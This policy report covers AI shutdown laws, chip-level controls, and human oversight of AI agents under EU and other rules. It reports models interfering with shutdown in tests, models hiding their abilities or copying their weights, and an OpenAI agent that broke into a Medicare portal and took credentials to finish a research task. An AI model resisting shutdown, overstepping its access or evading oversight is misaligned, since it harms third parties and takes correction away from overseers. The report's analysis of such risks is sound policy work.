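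To shut down a model hosted by several cloud companies, the developer needs either direct control over their servers or contracts that oblige them to act. The shutdown is complete only when the slowest host has finished. If each of five hosts had a 95% chance of stopping its copies within an hour, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all five would succeed would be 77% (0.95⁵). A duty on the developer alone is therefore weaker than one that also binds the hosts. SB 1047 would have extended the duty to operators of large computing clusters. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a cloud company has its own duty only if it earns enough from the technology.

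If the developer has published the weights, a shutdown duty doesn't reach downloaded copies, as the debate over SB 1047 showed. Large hosting companies could still refuse to run the model, which would reduce its number of users and its computing power, but a determined user with 16 suitable chips could keep running it. Safety depends on the decision to publish the weights, which the developer makes before a shutdown law is used.

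Theft has the same effect without the developer's consent. Over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. If the developer shut down its servers, its customers would lose the service but the thief's copy would still work. Good security beforehand and quick warnings to cloud companies that might unknowingly rent chips to the thief help more. The same is true if a model copies itself to an outside server. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least give the government early notice by requiring companies to report a model that gained unauthorised access to its own weights.

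*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu as saying that advanced closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, are already hacking other companies without authorisation. His call for urgency is reasonable, since a shutdown duty fits those models best. But the bill will not help against models with published weights if they become able to do the same.

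### When stopping costs too much

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. When the model stops, pharmacists can take over if the hospital still employs enough of them. If the hospital has cut pharmacist jobs because the model was doing the work, patients will wait longer or receive unchecked prescriptions. An electricity company that uses the same model to forecast demand could fall back on older software if someone has maintained it.

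The June order was a mild example of these harms. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though many customers could presumably switch to its other models. CEPA, a think tank, argued that although the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, it hurt the people who defend against them. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown.

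High costs make a shutdown less likely when it is needed. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would cause, *s* the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Stopping the model is worthwhile if *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the harm would be $50 billion and the shutdown would cost $2 billion, stopping the model is worthwhile if *p* × *s* is greater than 0.04.

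- If the shutdown would prevent all the harm, officials should order it once they think the danger is more than 4% likely.
- If half the harm would come from copies they can't reach, they should wait until it is more than 8% likely.
- If good fallbacks cut the cost to $200 million, and the shutdown would prevent all the harm, 0.4% is enough.

Real decisions also involve deaths and injuries that are hard to price, but fallbacks still let officials act on weaker evidence, which is usually all they have early in an incident. Officials may also wait longer than the calculation implies they should, because a disrupted hospital is much more noticeable than a disaster that didn't happen.

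The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and a graduated approach, in which a company could slow a model, disable one of its abilities, or move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. However, an earlier version could share the fault, and competitors may not have the capacity to serve all the displaced customers. If the stopped model did 40% of all AI work and each competitor could increase its workload by 10%, they could absorb only 15% of the displaced work. The bill also does not require hospitals and electricity companies to keep a fallback of their own, and the model's developer cannot hire the staff they might need for one, such as pharmacists.

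### Having a switch and having a model that allows its use

A developer can meet a requirement for a shutdown switch by installing the equipment and giving people authority to use it. A rule that the model must not interfere with the switch instead governs the model's behaviour, which developers influence through training but can't specify line by line as they can with ordinary software.

Tests have found some models interfering with attempts to shut them down. Some researchers reply that ambiguous instructions explain part of this, since it may be unclear which instruction takes priority when a model is told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown. This explanation weakens the claim that such models want to preserve themselves, but it is less reassuring to operators because people often give ambiguous instructions at work.

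No current test can certify that a model will never interfere with its own shutdown. The arithmetic for rocket termination systems also applies here, so 3,000 shutdown tests without interference would show only that the true rate was probably below about one in 1,000. A company that stopped 100,000 tasks a day might still face up to 100 cases of interference daily. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, or after someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. Testers also can't safely recreate the most important case, in which a highly capable system has a real opportunity to prevent its own shutdown.

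If a law required developers to guarantee that a model would cooperate with shutdown, they couldn't honestly do so. Cautious companies might stay out of the market, while others would certify their models on thin evidence. A better law would require a switch that works even if the model doesn't cooperate. The model should have no access to the switch's passwords or software, similar to the independent channel that rocket regulators require. Drills can test such a switch, though they can't prove how the model would behave in every emergency.

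Legislators should still consider the model's behaviour, because a system that accepts shutdown is safer than one that operators have to shut down by force. They can require developers to disclose what they have found about that behaviour without making them guarantee that they have found everything. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly do this by requiring companies to report, within 15 days, interference with a "lawful instruction" to shut down or a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

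The word "lawful" is useful because a model that shut down for anyone who asked would be easy to sabotage. The wording on interference also seems to cover an employee who disables the switch. But the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, where developers are most likely to see the problem first. A company could find repeated interference in its laboratory, release the model, and have nothing to report until it happened to a customer.

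### Controls in the chips

A shutdown duty can't reach copies of a model in other people's hands, so some researchers want to put controls in the chips that run them. In a 2024 proposal described on Slashdot, a technology news site, each chip would hold a digitally signed licence, which the chip's manufacturer would administer and a regulator would periodically renew. If the licence expired, the chip would stop working or slow down. If a regulator knew which chips a thief was using to run a stolen model, it could cut the thief off without their cooperation.

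With a 30-day licence, a thief could carry on for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to refuse renewal. A one-hour licence would stop the thief almost at once, but it would also stop a hospital whose internet connection failed for an afternoon. With either licence, chips already sold without the feature would keep working, and companies would take years to replace them.

A location check is a more modest measure. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 400 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not appear to be in Singapore, because the round trip would take about 45 milliseconds. The check works only if nobody can extract the key, and by itself it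 can only show that someone has moved the chip, not stop the chip from running.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be permanent flaws outside the owner's control and would help hackers. The 2024 proposal had acknowledged much the same danger. The objection is strong against expiring licences, because anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could disable hospitals' chips or license stolen ones indefinitely. Splitting the key between several organisations would reduce the risk but not remove it. The objection is much weaker against location checks, which don't let anyone turn a chip off.

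In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that they could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the report.

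The Chip Security Act is meant to prevent chip smuggling to China. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

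Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 5 December the measures are not law, but they have a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

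The Chip Security Act would not create a shutdown capability, even if it passed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Location signals are one option, but the department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that companies could move smuggled chips before an expected inspection. The text also does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would not help anyone stop a model in an American data centre.

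### Is the mandate only symbolic?

Opponents of mandates can cite the June order, which Anthropic carried out although no law required it to have a shutdown capability. This suggests that a mandate adds little where shutdown is easy. A mandate on the developer also adds almost nothing when the weights are public or stolen, which makes shutdown hard. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without the technical means behind it "a declaration rather than a control".

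Critics can add that a system capable of causing a catastrophe might well be able to avoid shutdown. It could hide its abilities while people are watching, copy its weights elsewhere, or make itself so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. A shutdown mandate could then do harm if public confidence in it made legislators feel less need to restrict the training of such systems.

Supporters reply that a company may be able to turn off its servers without being prepared to do so, as Knight Capital found in 2012. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. A legal duty could make a company settle in advance who decides on a shutdown, which customers to warn, and how to notify the other hosts. The June shutdown also involved a cooperative company and a model that did not resist, so it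 provides little evidence about harder cases.

A statute could also give the government clearer authority than it had in June, when it relied on export rules that were poorly suited to the purpose. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act resolves some of these questions. The homeland security secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, and would have to report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

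A panel advising Governor Newsom recommended something similar for California in November 2026. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers of large systems would have to show they could shut those systems down, and that the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". The panel's proposals are recommendations, and legislators can't introduce new bills until 7 December.

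Supporters' best evidence comes from past incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The models' developers could still stop them. In such cases, shutting a model down an hour earlier can reduce the number of victims, and it gives investigators time to find the fault before a more capable model has it.

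Which side is right depends partly on where the first serious danger arises. A shutdown duty is useful if the danger comes from a model on its developer's servers, but does very little if it comes from a downloaded or stolen copy. The answer also depends on whether people get any warning before the system can evade them, and whether companies would prepare properly without a law. The gaps in companies' safety frameworks suggest they would not, which favours a mandate.

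The evidence is more mixed on whether people would have enough warning to use a shutdown capability. The 2026 incidents had noticeable signs and left people time to act, so a mandate is worth having if more incidents like them are coming. A system that hid its abilities until it had copied itself would give people no such chance. Laws that govern whether companies may train such a system, and how well they must guard its weights, are the useful ones against that danger.

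## How do oversight rules apply to AI agents?

Existing law covers AI agents, but legislators mostly wrote oversight rules for software that produces an answer for a person to use. An agent acts on other systems while it works, and may hand part of the job to another agent before anyone reviews what it has done.

### Which assumptions agents strain

| What agents do | What oversight rules tend to assume | Where this goes wrong |
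|---|---|---|
| Take many actions a minute | A person can assess an output before it has any effect | The effects come faster than anyone can read |
| Work for hours on one task | The overseer can follow what the system is doing | An early mistake shapes hundreds of later steps that each look reasonable |
| Delegate to other agents | One provider designs the system and one deployer runs it | Several companies each control a part, and nobody oversees the whole |
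| Act on other organisations' systems | The deployer can stop the harm | The owner of the other system has no overseer, instructions or stop button |

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include agents, although agents are not a separate category. An agent with a high-risk use will therefore have to meet Article 14's requirements on human oversight. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

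*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to what an agent has already done is of limited use as oversight, yet Article 14 of the EU AI Act still requires oversight to be effective. The paper proposes that people set the agent's limits before it starts, supervise it while it runs and inspect its work afterwards, and suggests that Article 26 could make deployers responsible for this. This approach seems right for predictable work, but it helps less when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody thought to prohibit.

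### A claims agent for health insurance

Suppose a health insurer uses an agent to handle claims, and a customer claims €2,400 for a knee operation. The claims agent sends the invoice to a second company's agent, which checks the medical codes, and then to a third company's agent, which returns a fraud score. The claims agent pays or refuses the claim and writes to the customer and the hospital. Overnight, the insurer's premium agent uses the claims history to calculate what customers will pay next year.

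The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not mention claims, so the claims agent alone is probably not high-risk, although a wrongly refused claim could cost the customer more than a higher premium would. The premium agent is high-risk, and the agents connected to it may count as high-risk too. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring companies to assess multi-agent systems from end to end, so that splitting a system into modules doesn't avoid the high-risk category. The insurer might respond by letting the two agents share only a database. An authority would then have to decide whether sharing a database makes them one system.

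An insurer that uses an AI agent to handle claims is both provider and deployer if it built the agent, and only the deployer if it bought it. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the EU AI Act also requires a written agreement between the provider and companies that supply components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider can sign one with the supplier of a fraud-detection agent chosen in advance, but it is hard to see how this would work if the claims agent selects other agents while it is running.

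In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet presented a 2025 report by The Future Society, a non-profit. It found that the Act's duties cover both the underlying model and the finished agent. Everyone in the chain has responsibilities, but model providers have a particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources. A model provider is best placed to train a model to obey an instruction to stop, but it can't know how much an insurer, for example, lets its agent pay without approval.

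Some faults can't be attributed to a single company. Suppose an insurer's invoice agent marks an unfamiliar code as "uncertain", its fraud agent scores uncertain invoices as suspicious, and its claims agent refuses suspicious claims. All three agents have followed their instructions, but the customer has lost €2,400. *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, by Gardhouse and Oueslati, points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges risks that arise only between agents, but does not explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them. According to Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the Code does list collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers must evaluate. But a developer that evaluates its own model will not have tested this insurer's combination of three agents.

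### Does a general-purpose agent have an intended purpose?

Instead of a premium agent, the insurer might subscribe to a general-purpose agent that its provider advertises for any office task, and an employee might tell it to calculate premiums. High-risk status depends on the "intended purpose", which the provider's instructions and sales material help define. The provider could argue that an agent meant for any task has no particular purpose, and therefore no high-risk purpose.

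The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes it.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper about testing agents' safety, argues that when an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, the agent's provider carries the high-risk duties, because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. This reads too much into the guidelines. Arthur Cox explains that the passage on human involvement means that adding a human overseer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The passage doesn't settle who is responsible when a user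 chooses a new purpose. For that, the guidelines cite Article 25, under which anyone who gives an ordinary general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

If the agent's provider had clearly excluded premium-setting everywhere, the insurer would probably become the provider, although it could not redesign the agent's stop control. Without that exclusion, the original provider would have to design oversight for insurance, hiring, credit and every other listed use it had not excluded. Many providers will presumably write long lists of exclusions. The Commission's approach is still defensible because it ties the duty to how the provider sells the product, which the provider controls. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts.

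### Which step is the decision?

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score is an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. When agents pass results to one another with no person in between, many of the steps could count as automated decisions. If a claims agent nearly always refuses claims that a fraud agent has given a high fraud score, the fraud agent's supplier may be making decisions about customers it has never dealt with, and may owe them an explanation.

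A refusal to pay for an operation clearly has a significant effect on the customer. The effect of a request for more documents is less clear, although a three-week delay could be serious for someone who has already paid the hospital.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may base an automated decision on health data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The insurer therefore can't rely on contractual necessity alone. A cautious insurer would have an employee decide every refusal, and would seek consent for automatic payments because approving a claim also has legal effects. The employee also needs the original file, since she may otherwise never learn about the doctor's letter that the claims agent left out of its summary.

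### What must a stop reach?

Suppose the hospital changes its invoice format and the fraud agent starts misreading the invoices. If the claims agent settles 20 claims a minute and staff take 15 minutes to notice the fault and press stop, it will have settled 300 claims by then.

Closing the claims agent is only part of the job, because other agents may still be working on requests it sent them. A full stop would have to:

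- end the claims agent and any agents it has started
- cancel its open requests to suppliers' agents
- hold payments and letters that have not gone out
- revoke its passwords and access keys, so that leftover processes cannot act

None of this recovers money already paid. An instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds, and the sender generally can't reverse it without the recipient's agreement. The insurer can correct a wrongful refusal, but by then the customer may have cancelled her operation.

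The insurer can do much more beforehand. If it held every payment and refusal for an hour, all 300 would still be pending when staff pressed stop. Hardly any customer would mind waiting an extra hour for a reimbursement. The same delay would be unacceptable if a hospital needed approval for urgent treatment, so those requests should go to an employee. Article 14 requires a system to halt in a safe state but does not mention effects outside the system. For an agent that pays people, the provision would achieve little unless it covered at least the payments still in the queue.

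### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, has some of the best data on supervision. Much of the data concerns Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

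Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and intervening. They may also be tired of approving things. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approved 93% of the agent's requests. That figure does not prove carelessness, since most requests may well have been harmless. The study did not measure how many harmful actions users caught, which matters most for an oversight rule.

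On Anthropic's service for outside developers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. About 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions and tended to overstate human involvement, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. The data ends in early 2026, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a user can run the program to see whether it works. A claims handler has no similar way to test a decision to refuse a claim.

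Anthropic argues against laws that require people to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so this conclusion suits it, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that sending every action to a reviewer technically complies with Article 14 but defeats its purpose. The arithmetic supports them. If the claims agent handles 300 claims in 15 minutes and takes 12 actions on each, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 3,600 actions would need ten hours. If only refusals went to reviewers, and 30 of the claims were refused, spending two minutes on each would take one hour in total, so four reviewers could just about keep up.

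Monitoring requires a way to intervene, but the 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 agent products, found a few that act autonomously and have no documented way to stop them. For some business platforms, the only documented option was to stop all agents at once. Undocumented controls may exist, but a deployer can hardly train its staff to use them.

### Rules written for agents

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. It recommends that organisations limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, give each agent an identity linked to a responsible person or department, and set checkpoints where a person must approve certain actions, such as irreversible ones. It also recommends testing and continuous monitoring.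 Digital Policy Alert records an update on 20 May. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Chinese guidance overlaps with Singapore's framework on permissions and identity. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and urged organisations to check how exposed their installations were to the internet and to tighten identity checks and access controls. This is ordinary computer security advice, as is much of Singapore's framework. It suits agents because limits on what an agent can reach still work when it acts too fast for a person to review.

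### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training and testing broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of the portal, ran commands, and retrieved files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

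Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, uses for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said in the email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later corrected this. The company said it had delayed because it wanted to give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

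| Measure | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|
| Approval for consequential actions | Only if software had recognised the break-in as consequential and paused it; nobody could review billions of runs |
| Limited permissions | Yes; without live internet access, the agent could not have reached the portal |
| Agent identity | A little; Services Australia could have traced the visitor if it had noticed one |
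| Logs | Not by themselves; OpenAI had records but took up to 54 days to find the incident in them |
| Reversible actions | No; nobody can undo the copying of a file |
| A deadline for reporting | Yes, but only for the later delay; 72 hours from 12 August would have brought the news 26 days earlier |

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and serves saved copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. A stop button would have been useful after such an alert, but in June apparently nobody knew about the activity.

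Most of the rules for agents would not have applied to this internal model. Singapore's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model. Article 14 of the AI Act would not have applied because the Act largely excludes research before release, and an agent that looks up health statistics is not high-risk in any case.

Australia plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would close some of this gap. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wants a dedicated regulator with the power to impose significant penalties on companies that breach security duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The duties would include security controls at every stage of development and in deployment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI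 Medicare Breach* (2026), so they could apply to a model in training.

A reporting deadline would work poorly unless companies also had to monitor for incidents. If the deadline runs only from when a company learns of an incident, a company that rarely checks its logs has less to report. The proposed security controls could correct this if they included monitoring.

The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it is unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law. The new offence would avoid arguments about what an agent intended, but prosecutors would have to show which precautions were reasonable at the time. OpenAI could argue that in June, a month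 before its agents' break-in at Hugging Face became public, few people expected a research task about skin medicines to lead to a break-in. A company that gave an unsupervised agent live internet access today would find that argument much harder to make.

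## How can regulators check that oversight and shutdown work?

Regulators can test human oversight by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the overseers catch. They can test shutdown by ordering a drill and timing it. Few current laws require either test. Most only let a regulator confirm that a company has the right documents or controls, and New York City has struggled to check even the documents.

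### Documents, controls and results

Suppose an inspector visits a bank that uses an AI credit-scoring system. She can confirm that an oversight policy exists by asking for it, and that an override function exists by finding it on a loan officer's screen. But to learn whether the officers override the right recommendations, she needs records of what they did, or a test.

| Duty | What it mainly lets a regulator check | What could still be wrong |
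|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A document | The framework may not promise a shutdown |
| South Korea's rule on publishing a supervisor's name | A document | The supervisor may have no time to supervise |
| Stop function under Article 14 of the AI Act | A control | Staff may not know when to use it |
| Competent overseers under Article 26 of the AI Act | A control | They may miss most errors |
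| Annual stress tests for EU trading firms | Results under heavy load | A real fault may look nothing like the test |
| Meaningful human involvement under the GDPR | Results, usually after a complaint | Most people never complain |

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so an authority could demand proof that it works. But a busy inspector will probably check only that the system has a stop button.

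From December 2027, some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments. These documents could help inspectors decide whom to visit.

### The EU's checks before and after sale

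Before it is sold, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets its legal requirements. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the providers of most stand-alone systems, including credit scorers and CV-ranking tools, carry out this assessment themselves, and nobody outside the company has to test the stop function before sale. The provider reviews its quality management and technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

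Some systems need an outside assessor. The provider of a biometric system can do without one only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body.

A provider that follows a listed harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, so the authority must prove a breach. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records only one such standard, on quality management. That standard covers a company's internal procedures, so following it creates no presumption that anyone can oversee or stop the product. The standard on oversight is still a draft.

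After a system is sold, the authority can demand its documentation and datasets, and in some cases its source code. General EU product law also lets inspectors arrive unannounced and buy products under a false identity. An inspector could subscribe to a CV-ranking tool while posing as an employer, stop it halfway through a task, and check whether it still sends the rejections. To find out how a supermarket's recruiters use the tool, the inspector would need to see the supermarket's logs or visit it.

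Many countries were slow to decide who would do this work. On 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that nine of the 27 member states had designated both authorities the Act requires, and twelve more had legislative proposals pending. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not appointed its national supervisor.

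The law firm CMS gives a very different count in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. The two counts are compatible if many of those 2,000 are existing bodies that police products such as machinery or toys. Neither count shows how many authorities have staff who could test an AI system, so the number of working authorities in late 2026 is uncertain. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a government. Authorities have another year before the first high-risk rules apply.

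### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 concerns bias rather than human oversight, but it has applied since July 2023, long enough to show how a document-based AI law works in practice. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law sets no pass mark for the audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023 as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Only 11 employers had published both.

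These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while the law applies to only one of them. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no duty to publish one, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

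California's privacy rules and Vietnam's list of high-risk systems do not cover systems with enough human involvement. A regulator therefore has to check the human involvement before it knows whether the law applies.

The audits that employers did publish looked suspiciously good. They contained 386 ratios comparing how the tools treated different groups, and only nine were below 0.8, the level commonly used in American employment law as a warning sign of discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers may worry more about lawsuits than about the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day per violation, because publishing a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

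The state comptroller later audited the city agency that enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Applicants also have little reason to call if they don't know that software screened them. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

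Part of the problem was neglect, which the city can correct. The agency had not used its own review workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including that it ask employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new analytics division. The law also had some effect without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found employers avoiding the tools. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly people judged them in place of the tools.

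### Planting known errors

An inspector could test a bank's loan officers by adding 250 fictional applications to their normal queue over several weeks. The scorer's recommendation would be wrong for 50 of them and right for the other 200. Airport security already uses this method: software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

If the officers correct 40 of the 50 errors, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If they caught eight of only ten planted errors, the interval would be 49% to 94%, too wide to distinguish a mediocre team from an excellent one. The 200 sound recommendations show how often the officers overturn correct ones.

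The test works only if the inspector knows the right answer. Knowing it is easy when the scorer has misread someone's income and hard when the case is borderline. She can also plant only the kinds of error she has thought of. Officers may read more carefully than usual if they suspect a test or see unusually many errors.

Override rates and review times are easier to collect because the bank's software can record them, but harder to interpret. Suppose officers at two banks each override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, so both banks report an override rate of 2%. At the first bank, the scorer made 20 errors and the officers corrected them all. At the second, it made 200 errors and the officers corrected 20, leaving 180 people with the wrong decision.

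Differences between officers are more informative. If a bank assigns files at random, and one officer overrides 3% while a colleague has overridden none in 2,000 files, the bank should find out why. Review times can reveal only some failures. An officer who confirms a ten-page file in four seconds has not read it, but one who keeps it open for five minutes may not have read it either. If a regulator set a minimum time, some officers would leave files open for that long without reading them.

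### Timing a shutdown

An inspector could call an AI company at three in the morning, describe an emergency and ask it to stop a particular model. She would record how long staff took to decide, how long the last copy took to stop, and when customers' fallbacks took over. Test requests from outside the company could show whether any copy was still answering. To avoid cutting off hospitals, the company could stop one region at a time, but that would not test a complete shutdown.

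One successful drill proves little about reliability. If a shutdown works with probability *R* each time, and the drills are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. To show a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, a company with no failures needs enough drills that *R*ⁿ is no more than 1 − *C*. This gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

| Reliability to be shown at 95% confidence | Successful drills needed, with no failures | Time needed at one drill a week |
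|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 7 months |
| 95% | 59 | Just over a year |
| 99% | 299 | Nearly 6 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | More than 57 years |

To show 99% reliability, a company needs to run 299 drills without a failure, or 473 if it fails one. A company that passes a drill every month for a year has shown a reliability of only about 78%.

Engineers can automatically test the technical part of a shutdown thousands of times, and regulators can combine those results with fewer rehearsals of the human part, much as rocket regulators combine evidence about components. But the whole arrangement can be no more reliable than its weaker part. If the switch works 99.9% of the time and staff decide to use it in time 95% of the time, the arrangement works about 95% of the time, and improving the switch further would barely change that.

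Even a long run of successful drills may overstate how well a shutdown would work in an emergency. If a company runs 299 drills in one afternoon with the same staff and servers, the drills are not independent. Results from last year may not apply after the company changes its model or cloud host. Managers also have less reason to hesitate in a drill, because they aren't cutting off millions of paying customers. In a real emergency, an attacker or the model itself may have interfered with the controls. A single failed drill, however, is enough to reveal a problem, such as a company taking six hours to find every copy of its model.

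### Looking inside frontier companies

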